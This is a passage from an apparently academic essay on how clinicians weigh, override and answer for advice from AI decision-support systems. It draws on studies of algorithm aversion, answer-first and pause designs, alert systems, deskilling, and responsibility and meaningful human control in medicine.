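A professional may also override advice that she privately believes. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, explains this with a model in which a worker and an algorithm each predict which of two outcomes will occur. Skilled workers predict better than the algorithm and unskilled workers predict worse. The worker knows whether he is skilled, but his manager sees only both predictions and the outcome.

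The firm would do best if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm and skilled workers always used their own judgment. But then only skilled workers would override the algorithm, so a manager could tell from any override that the worker was skilled. Suppose half the workers are skilled and right 90 percent of the time, the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A skilled worker would then disagree with the algorithm in 26 percent of cases. Before the outcome is known, a manager should put the chance that a worker is skilled at about 43 percent if the worker agrees with the algorithm and 100 percent if the worker overrides it. The estimate should stay at 100 percent even if the override turns out to be wrong.

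An unskilled worker would therefore start overriding too. As more unskilled workers do this, overrides become weaker evidence of skill, and errors begin to damage a worker's reputation. In the equilibrium that Weitzner describes, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm even though they know it is probably right. They give its advice less weight than it deserves because agreeing makes them look replaceable. In some cases, the worker's final predictions are less accurate than the algorithm's.

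A less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse. Overriding it has a smaller downside because it is wrong more often. Skilled workers also disagree with it more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill.

Weitzner supports his theoretical model with other people's data. He cites an experiment by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients thought less of doctors who used computerized advice. He also cites a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. This fits his account, but as he acknowledges, some of the judges may have been mistaken. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary whether a manager sees the algorithm's output. If people follow good advice more often when nobody can compare their answer with it, reputation is part of the reason they override it.

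Concern about blame can have a similar effect. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed 13 obstetricians and midwives in England about a fetal monitoring system they had not yet used. Many expected to keep final responsibility, and one obstetrician remarked that you could not tell a court, "Oh the computer told me it's okay". Someone who expects to defend a decision alone has a reason to form her own view, which is useful if it makes her check the evidence but harmful if she departs from good advice only to show that she had a view. Concern about blame can also lead her to follow the system, if she expects more criticism for a mistaken override than for a mistake she shared with it.

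### Deciding before seeing the advice

Several research groups have tried to improve how people weigh advice by changing when they see it. Asking people to answer before they see the advice should keep them from being swayed by it before they have looked at the case. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first.

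Those who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. Committing to an answer therefore made them rely less on the advice without helping them tell when it was good. They also found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not take them any longer, which removes one common objection to the practice.

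The Nigerian study supports the same conclusion. All 21 workers wrote a full plan before they saw any advice, and they were still poor at choosing among the suggestions. A first answer gives people something to compare with the recommendation, but they still need to be able to tell which is better.

Seeing the advice first does not always harm accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 clinicians who diagnosed written cases with a specially designed language model. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who worked on the case first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. When a model is usually right, requiring doctors to answer before they see its advice may add little accuracy. The requirement could still be worthwhile, because without a record of the doctor's first answer, nobody can later tell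 whether the system changed her mind.

### Forced pauses

Other designs slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. An AI system made suggestions, some of which were wrong. Three of the designs delayed the suggestion: one had participants choose first, another made them wait, and the third showed it only when they pressed a button.

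Participants copied fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when a recommendation and its explanation appeared immediately, though they still copied some. They disliked the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking, and smaller for those who were probably most inclined to accept a suggestion without thinking. The participants were not professionals, and choosing an ingredient carries little risk. A pause that is tolerable in that task could be dangerous in an emergency department, and a doctor who has to wait 30 seconds for every output may use the time to answer messages rather than think about the case.

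A pause can also include a task for the person. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians engaged more deeply when they presented the case to the language model in a formal note, as if consulting a specialist. A visual layout of the model's reasoning also led them to inspect and criticize it more. The study had 12 participants, so it can suggest that such changes affect how clinicians engage, but not whether they improve clinicians' decisions.

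### Alerts only when an error is likely

A system can also stay in the background until it detects a probable mistake. Penda Health adopted this design for AI Consult after a first version in which clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used that version in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

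The next version, which the later randomized trial also used, checks the record automatically. If it finds no problem, it shows a green tick. For a moderate problem, it shows a yellow bell that the clinician may open. For a serious problem, it shows a red message that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change the plan or keep it.

The timing of the check mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was embarrassing. The designers moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. This was still too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

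Korom and colleagues studied the new version in 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The system also ran invisibly in the visits of clinicians without access, so the researchers could count how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing the alerts had hardly changed behaviour. It later fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. In the main study period, independent physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with access.

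The change cannot be attributed to the alerts alone. Between the two measurements, Penda also made the system faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed each one how they ranked on unresolved alerts. A trial that introduced these measures separately could show which of them mattered.

The design did seem to teach clinicians something. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among those with access, which suggests that they had begun to avoid some mistakes before the system could point them out. (Whether long use of such systems weakens skills is a separate question.)

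A system that alerts clinicians only to possible errors interrupts them less, but the absence of an alert then implies that the system found no error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and in 21 percent of those that ended with a green one. The signals were informative, but a clinician who took a green one as proof that her diagnosis was right would have been wrong about one time in five.

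In Weitzner's model, people override good advice to look skilled. The rankings at Penda created a different risk, because a clinician could look good by clearing red alerts and so had a reason to change the plan even when she thought an alert was mistaken. A clinic could reduce that pressure by reviewing a sample of unresolved alerts and crediting clinicians for justified overrides.

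## When clinician and system disagree, how is the autonomy of clinician and patient protected?

In a fictional case, a treatment system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinner for a small clot, but Dr. Parker would rather monitor her patient without the drug. She has to decide while the patient is waiting, whereas a clinic can review unresolved alerts afterwards to learn whether its clinicians were right to keep their plans. Pozzi and colleagues find three responses to such disagreements in the literature: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask a second physician. They accept that each is sometimes right but argue that none works as a general rule.

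### Deferring to the system

Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that if a system is better placed to know the truth, a practitioner's duty to seek the truth requires her to defer to it. They do not welcome this conclusion because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from deferring, but she then has to justify the exception.

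Grote and Berens (2020) discuss a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They find it hard to say how far she should change her mind without knowing how the algorithm reached its result. But they consider it reasonable for her to defer to the algorithm, since it probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians.

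Clinicians who reject an AI system's reading of an image are often wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear and could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation 499 times. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases, and 96 percent of those final diagnoses were correct. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, only 32 percent were correct. Professors and senior residents were right in a little under half of their rejections, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Accepting the recommendation in all 104 cases would have made 33 correct diagnoses wrong and corrected at most 71 wrong ones.

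Dr. Parker's situation is different because PE-TER is not clearly better than she is and works from different information. PE-TER compares the patient with similar patients who did best on the full dose, while she can see how stable the patient is and has heard about earlier bad experiences with anticoagulants. Pozzi and colleagues add that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors. That objection may weaken as systems improve, but her case would still differ from the ear images, which each have a correct diagnosis, because even a perfect forecast of clots and bleeds would not settle which risk this patient should take.

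### Overruling the system

Many guidelines require that clinicians be able to overrule a system, including guidance from the World Health Organization, which Pozzi and colleagues cite among others. This power lets a clinician stop a machine's error quickly and ensures that a person can always answer for the decision. Patients seem to want this too. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, several cardiologists and patients thought that professionals should always check the output and overrule it when necessary. Patients said that their trust depended on a valid model and on continued oversight by an experienced professional.

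Even with a right to overrule the system, Dr. Parker has to judge when to use it. A doctor who dislikes algorithms can use it as easily as one who has found an overlooked letter. Some of the cardiologists said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own view, which would make its advice useless when they were wrong.

Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of patients harmed by mistaken overrides, so they use an example from outside medicine. In 2015, someone overruled a computerized safety system on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people. The comparison is limited because keeping a rollercoaster stopped is usually safe, while either of Dr. Parker's options could kill the patient.

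They also object that overruling is all-or-nothing and would keep Dr. Parker from using PE-TER's advice to settle on a short course of the drug. This seems unfair to the guidelines, because a doctor who may reject a recommendation may also adapt it. Dr. Parker should choose the short course only if she thinks it better for this patient than both monitoring and the full dose, not just because it lies between them. It would still expose the patient to some risk of bleeding, and it might protect less well against new clots.

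### Asking a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". A physician makes a diagnosis, and the system then produces its own. She can proceed if the two match, but has to consult another physician if they conflict.

Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need another test. A doctor's reasons will not change how a diagnostic system interprets the data. Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague who gives a conflicting opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. They would not let the first doctor simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. Language models have weakened part of this argument because they respond to objections, but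 they cannot take responsibility either.

The rule can also improve accuracy. In the earlier example, the program is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent, so they disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the program is right in 18 of those cases. A second doctor who is also right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the others', would settle about 21 of the 26 correctly. With the 72 patients whom the first doctor and the program both diagnose correctly, that makes about 93 correct diagnoses, compared with 90 from always following the program.

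Doctors share training and habits, so a second doctor may repeat the first one's mistakes. If the second doctor settled fewer than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, the hospital would do better to follow the program.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that the rule requires nothing further when doctor and system agree. The two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a doctor who treats agreement as confirmation also has to justify doing so. They argue that if she cannot see the system's reasons, she needs a second physician whether or not the system agrees with her. The system would then save no time, which they consider a strong reason to reject the rule.

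Agreement gives clinicians confidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one clinician had decided not to give a patient fluids and learned that most colleagues had done the same, which provided "a little reassurance". Pozzi and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which the clinician and system agree but are both wrong.

Still, disagreement is a much better reason to call a colleague than agreement. In the numerical example, the first doctor and the program agree about 74 patients and are wrong about only 2. If the second doctor reviewed all 74, he would disagree with them about 16 times and be right only 1 or 2 of those times. Agreement is less reassuring if the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital could estimate how often they do by sending a small random sample of agreements to a second physician.

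The rule also depends on the physician making her diagnosis before she sees the system's. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that a physician who sees the system's diagnosis first could fit her own to it, so that no disagreement would appear. They suggest a system that responds only after she has committed to a diagnosis.

For the embolism case, Pozzi and colleagues argue that a second opinion could delay urgent treatment. This patient is stable, so a short telephone call may do no harm, but at night there may be nobody to call. They add that the second physician could recommend a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* adds that a second opinion takes resources and can introduce subjectivity. The subjectivity matters most if the two doctors agree about the risks.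 A colleague could tell Dr. Parker whether she has misjudged the danger of bleeding, but if she minds a bleed more than he does, his opinion only adds another doctor's preference.

### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues propose first asking whether the disagreement is about which evidence to use, how much that evidence counts, or what is valuable.

| Source of the disagreement | Example from the embolism case | What could help |
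|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PE-TER's data lack the referral letter that mentions a recent bleed | Entering the missing fact, or discounting the output |
| Weight of the evidence | PE-TER's data include the old bleed, but Dr. Parker expects it to raise the risk more than PE-TER's estimate does | Results from similar patients, another test or a second physician |
| Values | Dr. Parker accepts PE-TER's risk estimates but minds a bleed more than its recommendation implies | The patient's view of the two harms |

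Pozzi and colleagues group disagreements about acceptable risk with those about the weight of the evidence. Disagreements about risk fit better with those about values, because more data could not settle them.

A simple calculation separates the facts from the values. Let *c* be the amount by which the drug lowers the chance of a serious complication from the clot, and *b* the amount by which it raises the chance of a serious bleed. Let *w* be how bad a serious bleed would be for this patient compared with a serious clot complication. The drug is worthwhile if

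*c* > *w* × *b*, or in other words if *w* < *c*/*b*

Suppose that among 100 patients like this one, the drug would prevent 3 serious clot complications and cause 2 serious bleeds. The drug is then worthwhile for anyone who considers a bleed less than 1.5 times as bad as a clot complication. A patient who considers the two equally bad should take it, and a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad should choose monitoring, though both accept the same facts. If Dr. Parker expects 6 serious bleeds where PE-TER predicts 2, the threshold falls to 0.5, and she disagrees with PE-TER about the facts. She can tell whether a disagreement is about the facts or about how bad each outcome is by asking whether it would remain if she used PE-TER's risk figures.

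The patient's fear of bleeding affects *w*, but if the patient once bled heavily on a low dose, that should also raise the estimate of *b*. The fear may also rest on a mistake, such as the belief that half of all people who take the drug bleed. Dr. Parker should correct that mistake before she treats the fear as the patient's considered view.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably judge between rival authorities when they are not equipped to assess either. This is a good reason not to ask the patient whether Dr. Parker or PE-TER has the better estimate of *b*. But it does not justify excluding the patient from the decision, because neither Dr. Parker nor PE-TER is an authority on *w*.

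Appealing to caution does not help either. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations are cautious, since the full dose guards against the clot and monitoring guards against a bleed.

If Dr. Parker disagrees with PE-TER and the screen shows only "full dose", she cannot tell whether the system predicts few bleeds or gives them little weight. Developers could make this much easier to work out by displaying the predicted risks separately from the recommendation.

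Disagreement can also reveal that a case is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared language models with anaesthetists who rated how ill patients were before surgery. The models disagreed with the anaesthetists mostly on written cases that the anaesthetists had also disagreed about among themselves. So when a system disagrees with a doctor, her colleagues may disagree about the case too. Pozzi and colleagues suggest she could repeat a test, gather more evidence, adjust the dose or refer the patient to another specialist. They reject any standard protocol because the sources of disagreement vary so much. That leaves a doctor in a crowded emergency department with little guidance, though she could use their distinctions as a short checklist.

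### Whose ranking of outcomes does the system use?

Any treatment PE-TER recommends implies some value for *w*. Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this problem about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She argued that fixed and hidden value judgments in such systems could return medicine to paternalism. For example, if a list ranks treatments by expected survival, a patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects may assume the first entry is the best treatment overall. Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied that McDougall fails to distinguish advice from decisions. Doctor and patient can still choose another treatment, but they are less likely to do so if they don't realize the list ranks survival alone.

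Language models may also lean toward certain outcomes. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three models' advice on unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may burst, with the decisions of a team of specialists. When ChatGPT and the team disagreed, ChatGPT was significantly more likely to recommend intervention, however the researchers worded the case. Gemini had the same tendency when the case was written in the third person, but not when it was written in the first person. Claude showed no significant tendency either way. The team's decisions may reflect the specialists' own preferences, so the comparison does not show which advice was right. But Gemini's results are still troubling, because rewriting a case in the first person does not change the patient's values.

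McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which responds to the values and goals of individual patients. Debrabander and Mertes (2022) take up this idea in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. A value-flexible PE-TER would set *w* to the patient's own rating of how bad another bleed would be. With the figures above, it would recommend the drug when *w* is 1 and monitoring when *w* is 2.

Someone still has to find out what *w* is. People who have never had a serious bleed may not know how they would weigh it against a clot complication, and their answers may depend on how the question is worded. Some patients will care about things the designers left out, such as being well enough to look after a spouse. Others make up their minds only by talking the choice through, so a questionnaire filled in beforehand could commit them to a preference they would have changed after a short conversation.

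Adjusting systems to different populations solves only part of the problem. According to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the researcher Isaac Kohane thinks developers can and should tune models to reflect local laws, social norms and economic conditions. His Human Values Project tests language models in settings including rural India and cities in China and the United States. A local default may suit more patients than a worldwide one, but it would still be wrong for patients whose values differ from local norms.

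A program may show staff how it ranks values without giving a reason for the ranking. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe a 17-year-old who had taken HIV drugs all his life and began to refuse them in hospital. The nurses worried about his health but were also uneasy about forcing the drugs on him. An ethicist explained that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a patient, but that these drugs would work only if he took them twice a day indefinitely, which required his cooperation. A program might have given the same advice and shown that autonomy outweighed health, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that this would have explained nothing, like saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

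Their argument concerns programs that learn ethical verdicts from labelled cases. A language model could write out the ethicist's argument for the nurses to judge. If PE-TER uses the patient's own *w*, it can also give a real reason, that this patient minds a bleed more than a clot complication. But asking the teenager for his values would not have settled whether the nurses should respect his refusal, because their duty to protect his health was a reason not to.

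Byrnes and Robinson also think that ethical advice from a program is pointless if staff can ignore it, because they will follow it only when they already agree, and dangerous if they must follow it, because nobody can stop its mistakes. But a human ethicist can help staff without giving them orders, because she gives them reasons that may change their minds. The dilemma is therefore serious only for advice that comes without such reasons.

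### Three things called autonomy

Autonomy can mean at least three things that a system might threaten: the clinician's freedom to depart from its advice, her ability to reach a sound decision without it, and the patient's control over treatment. The patient has that control when their informed preference settles the choice between medically reasonable options. One doctor may have full permission to override a system but no longer be able to read a scan without it. Another may be highly skilled but bound by a strict rule to follow it. Either could ignore what the patient wants.

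Clinicians who are officially free to override a system may still face pressure to agree with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. Concern about liability may add to the pressure. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes twenty minutes, doctors will agree more often than the evidence warrants. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by requiring one sentence of justification for either choice, which would also partly meet Jongsma and Sand's demand that doctors justify agreement.

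Low rank can also make it hard for a clinician to disagree with the system. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is confidently wrong. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question it". These are opinions, not observations of how junior doctors behave. Still, a department could tell juniors explicitly that they may disagree with the system and whom to call when they do.

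The patient's control depends above all on conversation. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles. According to some of them, physicians will have to explain a system's output and relate it to the patient's preferences and concerns. This takes time, and the American College of Physicians, in recent guidance summarized by epocrates, warns against using the time AI saves to see more patients instead of having longer conversations with them.

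### Does working with AI weaken clinicians' own skills?

In the literature that Schuitmaker and colleagues reviewed, a common fear was that physicians would lose skills they no longer used, much as pilots may come to depend on the autopilot. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) later measured a change in what doctors could do without AI. They studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

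After the introduction of AI, the doctors carried out some examinations with it and others without it, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 examinations after it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

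Loss of skill is only one possible cause, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The doctors also performed 734 examinations with AI in the second period, for a total of 1,382, up from 795 in the first period, so they may have been busier or more tired. They found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier rate. AI usually raises detection, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered the rates both with and without AI, though weaker skills could have done so too.

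The doctors may still have known how to recognize an adenoma but searched less actively without the marks they were used to seeing on suspicious spots. Patients would be worse off either way, but a lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it.

Penda Health's clinicians in Kenya, however, seemed to learn from their system, as their first-check red alerts fell. But that system comments on what a clinician has already written, whereas the colonoscopy software helps during the search. Clinicians may keep a skill better when they use it before the software responds. Kempt and Nagel make a similar claim for their rule, which still requires physicians to produce the first diagnosis, although they see over-reliance as a more pressing risk.

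Unlike experienced doctors, trainees are still developing their clinical judgment. Heslin, an emergency physician, describes a growing problem in medical education in which AI recommendations conflict with trainees' own judgment. A trainee who always sees the recommendation first may never learn to form the independent judgment needed to disagree with it.

### When the three conflict

Protecting one kind of autonomy can reduce another. Suppose Dr. Parker's patient decides that struggling for breath again would be worse than another bleed. The patient now wants the full dose, which PE-TER also recommends, but Dr. Parker still prefers monitoring. If she overrules PE-TER, she also overrules the patient. A rule that bound her to a value-flexible PE-TER would give this patient more control, but it could harm another patient whose recent bleed is recorded only in a referral letter.

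A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by treating disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values. It could give clinicians wide freedom to reject a recommendation because the system missed or misjudged something, and much less freedom to reject one because they rank the harms differently from an informed patient. Dr. Parker should not have to give a treatment that she considers plainly harmful, and her own convictions may be at stake. But guidelines allow either option for a clot this small, so the patient's ranking of the harms should normally decide.

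Preserving clinicians' ability to judge without the system can also conflict with patients' interests. An endoscopy unit might switch off its AI one day a week to keep its doctors in practice. Doctors may be more likely to miss an adenoma on that day, and most of the benefit would go to later patients. The unit could tell patients about this and let them choose another day, but the AI-free day would end if nearly everyone did. Doctors could instead practise recognizing adenomas on recorded examinations, which puts no patient at risk, but they would still need real examinations to practise steering the camera so that no part of the bowel goes unseen.

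## Who must answer for a decision made with algorithmic advice?

A clinician who is free to reject a recommendation can expect to be asked why she followed or rejected it. Suppose Dr. Parker gives her patient the full dose of blood thinner recommended by PE-TER, the fictional treatment system, and the patient bleeds badly. The family may ask her to explain, criticize her or sue her. She is answerable if she can give them her reasons. She is to blame if she did something wrong without a good excuse, such as leaving a referral letter unread when she had time to read it. She is liable if the law requires her to compensate the patient.

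Each of these can exist without the others. If Dr. Parker read the letter, talked to the patient and gave the drug for good reasons, she can answer for the bleed without being to blame for it. If she ignored the letter and the patient did well anyway, she is to blame but owes nothing. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury caused by the breach.

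### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have excused people who did not control what they did or did not understand it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) gives the modern version of this view, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she controlled it and understood well enough what she was doing and what would probably follow. She is not excused if she lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence.

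Habli and colleagues apply the conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The record does not include fluid lost through the skin and breath, so developers could not give the system that information. It might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

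The doctor can refuse to give the fluid, and Habli and colleagues accept that she meets both conditions for that final choice. But she cannot change how the system interprets the data, and she may not know how it arrived at the dose. She has a reason to refuse if the patient looks overloaded with fluid, but if the mistake concerns something she cannot see, the system is too opaque for her to catch it.

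Time pressure weakens both conditions even when the system is easy to understand. A unit with 20 sepsis patients would receive 120 dose recommendations a day. If each takes five minutes to check properly, checking them all takes ten hours. A doctor with only two hours must accept or ignore most of them unchecked, so her right to refuse gives her less control than it appears to. Her ignorance is also not negligent if the hospital gave her no time to check.

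Habli and colleagues conclude that calling a system "advisory" puts clinicians in a dilemma. Clinicians gain little from the system if they form their own opinion every time, but they lose control and knowledge if they accept its advice blindly. Habli and colleagues overlook a third option, which is to rely on the system by default and spend the time looking for exceptions, as in Lange's rule.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

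In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does, but perhaps nobody can do so if the machine learns its behaviour from data. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, describe this gap as a situation in which someone suffers a wrong and no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

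The argument works better for blame than for answerability. Even if nobody could have predicted that a program would misread a particular scan, its developers knew that it would misread some, and so did the hospital when it bought the program. Both can explain why they thought the risk acceptable and what they did to limit it. A patient may therefore have nobody to blame for an unforeseeable error and still be entitled to explanations from several people.

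The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite danger, undeserved blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent and thereby protecting the technology and the organization behind it.

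Radiologists have some reason to expect to be held responsible. *Radiologist burnout* reports a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the United Kingdom and Ireland, reports that courts had until then seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

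Whether a clinician who uses an opaque system is a scapegoat depends on what she could have known and done. Neither Matthias nor Elish shows that such a clinician is never responsible.

### Answering for the choice to rely on a system

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that moral responsibility stays with the clinician because software cannot bear it. They also say that if a tool has been shown to reduce errors in a task, refusing to use it without justification is itself a professional failure. Clinicians would therefore have to answer for rejecting such a tool as well as for relying on it. A clinician who cannot explain a tool's output may still be able to explain why she relied on it.

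Suppose she sees a patient with a 10 percent chance of an embolism. She uses the diagnostic program from the earlier examples, which flags 90 percent of people with a clot and clears 90 percent of people without one. The program clears him, so she sends him home, and two days later he collapses from a clot it missed. She followed bad advice and cannot say why the program failed. But among 1,000 such patients, the program clears 820, of whom 10 have a clot. She can tell the family that about 1 cleared patient in 80 still has a clot, and that treating or testing all of them further would also have carried risks. If she also checked that he resembled the people in the validation study and told him when to come back, she can give a good answer for sending him home.

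If a different patient's symptoms had put his chance of a clot at 50 percent, it would still have been 10 percent after the program gave the same all-clear. Sending him home based on the program's label alone would be hard to defend, even if he turned out to be well.

Now suppose the program flags another patient, and Dr. Parker withholds treatment because she thinks the suspicious shadow is a flaw in the image. The patient did have a clot, so she rejected good advice. If the radiographer had noted that the patient moved during the scan, and a repeat scan looked clean, she can give a reason for trusting her own reading this time. Her answer is poor if she rejected the flag only because she had thought a clot unlikely. The 50 percent chance of a clot after a flag already includes her initial estimate of 10 percent, so she would be counting that estimate twice.

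The view therefore holds up in both cases, because her responsibility depends on her grounds for trusting the program or herself, not on how the patient fared. It has two limits. She cannot answer for a fault nobody told her about, such as a software update that made the program miss small clots. And even with a good record to rely on, she still needs a reason she can share for giving this patient the full dose.

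### Control by people and software together

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that we judge control by looking at the whole process, including the people, the software and the rules they work under. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about how individuals control their own actions. Human control is meaningful, on their account, if the process meets two conditions, which Pozzi and Santoni de Sio restate for medicine:

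- Tracking: the process responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. When those reasons change, its result changes too.
- Tracing: at least one person in the process understands what the system can really do and recognizes her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

If PE-TER reads the referral letter that mentions last week's bleed and withdraws its recommendation, the process tracks that reason, even if Dr. Parker would have signed whatever it recommended. The process also tracks it if only Dr. Parker receives the letter, as long as she has time to read it and may change the order. Under a strict rule she may not change it, so tracking fails even though she is present and well informed.

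Tracing is also necessary because a process could respond to every relevant fact without anyone in it understanding why. The patient would get the right treatment but have nobody to ask about it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that tracing responsibility to someone remote, such as a lawmaker, isn't enough, and that the physicians who treat the patient need meaningful control too.

The account does not specify which reasons are relevant. A hospital that wants to save money could have a process that responds perfectly to its managers' reasons and to nobody else's. Santoni de Sio has warned that people may mistake the dominant reasons for the relevant ones.

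### Whose testimony counts

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a process cannot respond to a patient's reasons if nobody listens to her. Their example is NarxCare, software used in the United States that gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they decide whether to provide strong painkillers. The software's maker has not fully disclosed how it calculates the score, but the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva reports that a criminal record can raise it, as can long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which people in rural areas often have to make for ordinary care.

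In one case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition, because she had a high score. Staff gave her no chance to explain. Her record turned out to include medication for her pet. She was best placed to spot the mistake, but the score had already made her seem untrustworthy.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this an epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a source of knowledge. They describe three ways it can keep a patient's reasons out of a decision. Staff may treat her only as a source of data and not ask for her account. After repeated dismissals, she may lose confidence in her ability to give one. Or she may be able to give one but keep quiet because she expects nobody to believe her.

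Some evidence supports the first of these. In studies that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, clinicians reported refusing to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, and often cutting off communication about them. The other two are plausible but rest mainly on research about injustice in general, not on studies of patients with risk scores.

Doctors can listen to a patient without believing everything she says, and they look at prescription records partly because some patients lie to get opioids. But a claim that a prescription was for a dog is easy to check, and a process that never checks it fails the tracking condition whether or not anyone is prejudiced. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also accept that testimony matters less in some fields, such as radiology.

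NarxCare also puts pressure on doctors. According to Oliva, a doctor who prescribes opioids to someone with a high score risks legal liability and even the loss of her licence. She is officially free to ignore the score, but it is safer for her to follow it and leave the patient in pain.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

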